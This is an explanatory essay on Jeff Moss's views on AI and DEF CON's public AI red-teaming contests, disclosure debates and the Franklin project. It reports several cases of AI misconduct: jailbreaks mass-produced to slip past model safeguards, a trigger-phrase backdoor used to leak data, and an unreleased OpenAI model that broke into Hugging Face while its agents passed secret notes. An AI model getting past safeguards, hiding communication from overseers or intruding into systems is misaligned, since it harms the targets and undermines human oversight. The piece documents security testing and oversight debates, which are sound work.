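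*To Err is AI* (2024), by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, some of whom were on the panel, reports that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. The Almanack gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the contestant had found one more instance of a known weakness. This frustrated many hackers, who were used to software in which a single working attack proves the flaw. On the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for proof of a systematic failure. Contestants then mass-produced jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and by the evening the panel had stopped paying for them. One security engineer, annoyed at first that single prompts did not count, benefited from the $50 payments and was annoyed again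 when jailbreaks no longer earned them. He then learned to build a case for a systematic failure and left with $2,350.

A policy researcher instead read the model card, which stated that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. These could include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up, and the developers changed the card to rule that use out. The panel also noticed a mistake in the set-up while reviewing the contest's reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, when it could have blocked the answer.

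*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, called the second contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. It was much smaller, but it led a developer to change its documentation within two days. The AI Village built its third contest, announced at DEF CON in 2025, around evaluations as well.

### DEF CON Franklin

Moss had a larger part in DEF CON Franklin, which DEF CON and the University of Chicago launched in August 2024. Michigan Public (2025) credits the project to Moss and Braun, who co-organised the first Voting Village. Braun, who runs Franklin, had just left the White House, where he was acting principal deputy national cyber director. Franklin publishes the Hackers' Almanack, a yearly report that covers the whole convention as the 2017 report covered voting machines. It also sends volunteers to water utilities that cannot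 afford security staff. In the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *First Water Utilities Take Volunteer Cyber Help*, Moss called Franklin DEF CON's first attempt to turn one weekend into "doing good things year round".

Braun had to close the volunteer sign-up page after about 350 people responded, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*, and a nine-month pilot matched some of them with six water systems in four states. By August 2026 the project had reached seven states, but the country has some 150,000 water and wastewater systems, far more than volunteers can visit (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Franklin therefore also began to offer utilities commercial monitoring software. When the software detects a problem, the vendor alerts the utility, which can fix it or call in a volunteer (Cybersecurity Dive).

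### The quarrel over red teaming

Franklin released the first Almanack in February 2025. Its opening chapter, "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", takes its main argument from Cattell, who had by then run both contests. He argued that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible" while the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. Standard tests look for known problems, and red teaming is supposed to find the others. But a tester can call unexpected behaviour a flaw only if the developer has stated what the model should do, and most model cards don't do this properly. Cattell added that what governments and companies call red teaming is often just running a set of standard tests. Even the largest company cannot write tests for every use of a general-purpose model.

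Cattell wanted developers to start by listing intended and forbidden uses. They would then agree on common formats for tests and adapt the software industry's disclosure programmes to AI, so that outsiders could report a bad test as well as a bad model. A report would need statistics showing that a safeguard fails too easily in a situation the developer meant it to cover. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* compared the plan to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, the shared catalogue of software flaws that dates from 1999. Cattell thought security should make each break "expensive and short lived", but he did not expect unbreakable models.

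The Almanack's editor, Adam Shostack, was less sure about disclosure. Telling a software maker first protects its customers, but Shostack pointed out that for many uses of AI, the only organisation at risk is the one that runs the system, so the case for keeping a flaw secret may be weaker. Moss wrote the epilogue, which is about keeping the internet and knowledge open and does not mention AI.

Defenders of public contests worry about private testing. According to the 2023 report, when companies test behind closed doors, the people who build a model also decide what counts as proof that it works. McGregor and colleagues, including Cattell, wrote that "without effective citizen testing, AI systems are tested on citizens themselves." Chowdhury told CyberScoop that the organisers were trying to understand "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings".

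Cattell's own second contest is evidence against the word "impossible", because it had a model card and the finding about legal advice came directly from a gap in that card. But the contest also supports his main point, because the existing documentation was insufficient and the organisers had to write the card specially. The 2023 contest had no model card and set its own tasks instead, which produced useful examples but no failure rates. Public testing works much better on a documented model, but contest organisers cannot force a developer to document one.

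The reporting system that Cattell wanted still did not exist a year later. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts, one of them from the AI Village. Many researchers did not know where to send a report. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that sends one report to several recipients at once, which would solve the duplication but not the problem of vague model cards.

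Franklin's second Almanack, again edited by Shostack, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026), it covered demonstrations in which AI agents found unknown flaws and cloned the voices of air traffic controllers, and it described global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative". Franklin called for standards bodies that are independent of governments and trusted worldwide, because industry had not filled the gap. This goes further than Cattell's plan, which left much of the work to developers. An independent body could define a proper test, but it would still need companies to give it access to models they keep on their own servers.

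### August 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI had spread beyond a single village. In *Harness Up for Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026), Forrester described a conference whose keynotes and briefings centred on models, agents and software flaws, and complained that the people who use these systems "barely registered". Semgrep, a security vendor, studied 2,295 talks given over two years at Black Hat, DEF CON and a smaller neighbouring event. Its report, *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), found that AI talks had increased by more than 10 per cent and were more often about attack than defence.

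The most important talk for Black Hat's role as a testing ground for AI came on 5 August, when Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer there, discussed a security incident that OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI executives had spoken publicly about how it happened. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Dalton said that improvements in models must come to help defenders more than attackers, and that otherwise "every increase in intelligence favors the attacker".

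In the earlier contests, people had attacked models or used them to repair software. Here a model was the attacker, its targets had not agreed to a test, and its developer explained the failure to the professionals who would have to defend against the next such attack. Cisco had sued Black Hat in 2005 over a talk about flaws in its routers, but OpenAI sent its own staff to discuss its failure there, which suggests that a leading AI company now sees the conference as a proper place to do so. Moss can take some credit for this as Black Hat's founder, though he had sold it more than twenty years before.

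The talk was still OpenAI's own account, and the audience could not examine the model the way visitors to the Voting Village had examined voting machines. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, to assess how the models behaved.

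## What does Moss himself say about AI?

Most of what Moss has said about AI comes from his short speeches opening conferences, where he tends to raise a question and move on. He talks more about who controls data and who is responsible for mistakes than about how the models work. His latest substantial remarks are from April 2026, when he went to Singapore for the first DEF CON there.

### Black boxes and shadow AI

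On 29 April Moss spoke at a trade show next door to DEF CON's convention in Singapore. DEF CON's partner there was HTX, the government's technology agency for the police and other public-safety services. HTX's *Jeff Moss urges global collaboration in AI advancement on Day 2* (2026) reports that he saw no single remedy for "black-box" models, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect and which may therefore hide bias or malicious behaviour. He wanted more transparency, closer cooperation between policymakers and researchers, "outcome-based regulation" and more accountability from the biggest technology companies. One of his reasons, according to the Straits Times' *Cybersecurity expert urges more accountability and transparency in the use of AI*, was that secrecy gives criminals and governments opportunities to misuse AI. ThreatCluster's *Calls for AI Accountability at DEF CON Singapore Amid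 Rapid Cybersecurity Threats*, an automated digest of press reports, adds that without clear accountability it is hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Outcome-based regulation sets the result a system must achieve and leaves the method to its maker. A rule for a model that assesses loans might limit how often it wrongly rejects creditworthy people from any one group, and a regulator could check this from the model's decisions without looking inside it. This works for bias, which shows up over many decisions, but much less well for hidden malicious behaviour. If somebody has trained a model to leak data only when it meets a certain phrase, the model will pass every test that leaves the phrase out, and the first bad outcome may be the theft of the data. Inspectors would need to know how the developer trained the model, so Moss has good reason to ask for transparency as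 well.

The trade show included AI for scanning crime scenes and a symposium on biometrics. HTX does not report Moss saying anything about holding governments accountable for how they use such systems, but HTX is a government agency and was writing about its own event.

In an interview with the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, *‘Shadow AI’ emerging as major cybersecurity threat*, Moss also warned that companies and their staff could be exposing sensitive data unintentionally. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, such as a private chatbot account used to summarize a confidential contract. Later reporting supports the warning. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) found that many companies have tools that record how much text an AI agent processes and what it costs, but tools for detecting an agent that exceeds its permissions are still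 immature, so these companies may have trouble tracing where their data went.

### AI as cheap prediction

Moss gave his fullest account of what AI is when he opened Black Hat on 9 August 2023. He described it as a way of making predictions that kept getting cheaper. He said that the more problems security teams could turn into prediction problems, the sooner they would benefit. Dark Reading's *Black Hat Opens With Call to Steer AI From Predictions to Policy* (2023) quotes his example: "Instead of doing normal log analysis, you're doing a prediction analysis."

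A log records what happens on a computer system, such as who logged in, when and from where. In normal log analysis, somebody writes rules, such as one that raises an alarm after five wrong passwords. That rule won't catch a thief who has stolen an accountant's password and types it correctly the first time. A predictive system has learned from old logs that this accountant works on weekdays, from one city, and opens about 40 files a day. When the account logs in from another country at three in the morning and downloads 4,000 files, the system rates that as very unlikely and raises an alarm, although nobody wrote a rule for it.

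The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Say a company has 100,000 logins a day, ten of them by thieves. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest logins will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct. Even if predictions become almost free, a person or another system will still have to check them.

Moss's description of AI as prediction fits language models, which write by predicting the next piece of text, but it fits less well now that companies use AI agents, which take actions on their own. In log analysis, a wrong prediction wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but an agent that is allowed to close accounts or delete files can do damage by acting on one. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) summarises a warning from Microsoft's David Weston that agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions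 as employees do, but without the oversight that would make them accountable. Defenders need to know what an agent can access and who can stop it, which Moss's description doesn't cover.

In 2023, Moss compared AI to smart cars, which use models of human driving to predict when they should brake or turn, and then act on those predictions. He expected security decisions to work the same way.

### Who may train on what

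In the same speech, Moss objected to a change in Zoom's terms of service that let the video-call company train AI on some customer data without first asking permission. "I'm not cool with that," he said, complaining that there was no button for "Don't train me, bro". He called this the next battle on the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Report from Black Hat* (2023), published that Friday, noted that Zoom had since clarified its practices.

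He also asked whether a company has the right to take pictures from a photography site and train a for-profit system on them. He thought authentic information would become harder to find, and wondered whether people would pay extra for a painting or piece of music made by a human.

These complaints call for different remedies. Zoom has a contract with its customers, so it can offer them the button Moss wanted, and they can leave if it refuses. A photographer whose pictures were scraped may never have dealt with the developer or even know that it has them, so an opt-out is of little use. The photographer needs developers to publish what they trained on. European lawmakers were then proposing a similar requirement for copyrighted material, and Moss's CISA council moved in that direction with its 2024 advice on open-source models. Disclosure alone would not give the photographer a right to refuse,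 and Moss has left open whether there should be one.

His position is also in tension with his argument for keeping knowledge open. DEF CON gives away recordings of its talks, and companies can usually scrape anything that is open to readers. Judging by his phrase "for-profit", he may object less to machines reading public work than to companies selling the result without asking, though he has not spelled this out.

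Control over one's own data has since become a theme of the whole convention. The theme of DEF CON 34, in August 2026, was "Agency", which the forum moderator sleestak explained in *DEF CON 34 Theme Announcement* as "self-determination in our use of tech". In *DEF CON 34*, an attendee's account, Faile (2026) stresses that this meant owning your data and choosing technology that works for you, and had nothing to do with AI agents. Moss did not sign the announcement, but it matches what he has said elsewhere. According to the notes to SquareX's *DEF CON's Next Chapter and New Browser Security Frontiers*, a podcast on which he was a guest, he discussed a move towards platforms such as Mastodon, a social network run by many independent operators, where algorithms that amplify posts matter less.

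### A chance to help write the rules

Moss was hopeful about AI regulation in 2023. He said at Black Hat that governments had failed to get ahead of earlier technologies but were starting early this time. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, the year before. He thought officials would now ask outsiders for their views on a proposed rule, the use of training data, or naming a person responsible for an algorithm. He urged security professionals to get involved and "help steer the future".

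Three years later, outsiders have gained a say in some places, but the opportunity Moss saw in Washington in 2023 has largely gone. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, argued at the opening of Black Hat 2026 that regulating AI would stifle innovation and could not keep pace with the technology. By contrast, MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed a month earlier on 6 July, that from 2028 will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. AVERI, which promotes such audits, had endorsed the bill. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits the companies that sign it to giving qualified outside evaluators enough access, information and time. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI,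 complains that such rules require secure audits but include little detail on how to carry them out.

Moss himself sounded less hopeful in February 2026, when DEF CON Franklin released its second Almanack. In a statement published by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, he said that over the 33 years of DEF CON, "policymakers could not keep up" with the flaws researchers had found. He mentioned cryptography, privacy, disclosure, the liability of companies that make vulnerable products, and elections. He did not mention AI, although the Almanack did.

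The history of voting machines supports his point. Virginia kept using the WINVote for years after its flaw became known, and AI changes much faster than voting machines do. Moss and Cairncross agree that lawmakers are slow, but Cairncross takes this as a reason not to regulate, while Moss takes it as a reason for lawmakers to listen to hackers sooner. Outcome-based rules would partly answer Cairncross's objection, because a rule that specifies a result does not go out of date whenever developers change their methods.

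### Attackers and defenders

At another Black Hat opening, Moss said that "the technology we are delivering favors offense", and gave machine learning as an example. He argued that attackers face a purely technical problem, while defenders also have to decide on budgets, strategy and what to protect. LinuxSecurity's *BHUSA Insights* reports these remarks without a date.

He was more optimistic in August 2025. On the closing panel at Black Hat, he and Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, agreed that AI would help defenders enforce security across their systems by quickly shutting down accounts and sending malicious code for review. Speed matters because a thief with a stolen password may need only minutes to copy what he wants, and a human analyst may not see the alarm until morning.

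Adkins added that people would take a while to trust such tools, and the false alarms show why. If the company with 100,000 logins let its system block every login it flagged, it would turn away about 1,000 honest users a day to stop nine thieves. In a hospital, one of those users might be a doctor who needs a patient's records. Automatic enforcement therefore needs much more accurate predictions or milder responses, such as asking the user for a second proof of identity.

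IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025) also quotes Jason Haddix, the head of a security company, who thought AI's scale would help defenders more than attackers. Moss's reported claim was only that it would help defenders. Ian Paterson, chief executive of the security firm Plurilock, thought attackers had the edge because they have no compliance department to slow them down. Moss had said something similar about defence and politics.

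Events since then have favoured the pessimists on one point, the repair of software. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that three prominent specialists, Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, thought AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. In August, the security company Palo Alto Networks said its automated system had confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects within two months, according to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026). Even when defenders find a flaw first, it remains dangerous until somebody has written a repair and users have installed it, and attackers can run similar systems. Forrester reported that Weston told Black Hat AI was making flaws cheaper to find and exploit. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". An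 open letter with more than 100 signatories, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), warned that the time to prepare was short.

Moss's case is strongest inside an organisation's own network, where the organisation can close an account without asking anyone. It is weaker for shared software, where the defender has to wait for someone else to fix it.

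### Technology and politics

Moss has been careful not to predict too much about AI. "It feels like it's getting different faster," he told Black Hat in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024). A year later he asked the audience who really understood what was going on, and answered "Nobody", because so many things were changing at once. "We don't fully know what AI will disrupt yet," he said in the same speech, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025).

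Moss advised staying adaptable. *Black Hat USA 2025*, an attendee's notes on his 2025 speech (TylerM, 2025), records his view that organisations that optimise too much become brittle, and that they should plan to keep their options open. Moss also asked whether companies adapt technology to their culture or let it change them. WeLiveSecurity (2025) applied the question to a hotel chatbot, which told its correspondent that the gym closed at 6 p.m. and could not say where it was. A staff member said the gym was on the third floor and never closed.

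Moss has often said that technology has become political. In August 2024, he interviewed Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, at DEF CON. Conference Intel's *Fireside Chat*, a machine-written summary, credits him with the idea of a "sorting war" that was splitting up the world's technology. He explained the idea at greater length in Cape Town in May 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the database company MongoDB removed Russian projects from its platform, and Visa stopped processing payments in Russia to avoid breaching American sanctions. India banned TikTok after a border clash with Chinese troops, and TikTok estimated that the ban had cost it about $3 billion. One action set off another, and security specialists ended up on a side they hadn't chosen. *In polarising world, cyber security faces ‘great sorting’* (Carew, 2025) reports his advice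 not to jump until forced to.

At Black Hat that August, Moss added that sanctions and bans limit cooperation and reduce revenue, which slows innovation. He made the argument again in Singapore, saying that "all problems are global problems" and that barriers to communication make a system more brittle. The argument is persuasive for security research, since a flaw in widely used software affects every country that runs it, but less so to a government whose bans are meant to slow a rival's innovation. Cairncross called AI "a tremendous story of American innovation", which suggests that Washington sees it partly as a race.

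DEF CON's conduct shows how hard Moss's advice is to follow. He told the Black Hat audience that the convention had to certify that it used no equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before people from the US Defense Department could attend. That may have been a sensible concession to keep those guests, but it also meant taking a side, and hackers who dislike DEF CON's military ties could fairly say that nobody forced the convention to make it.

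### Loss of control, a pause and extinction

Moss's public remarks on AI concern security, data rights and accountability. He has no known public position on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, or on whether developers should pause. He worries about hidden behaviour in black-box models, but a criminal or a government could have put that behaviour there, so this worry is not a position on any of those questions.

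Others have used his convention to discuss larger dangers. In *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), an essay linked to a DEF CON keynote, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI could do great harm by exploiting loopholes in tax law, finance and democratic institutions while doing exactly what people asked of it. Moss has not publicly endorsed or rejected this argument.
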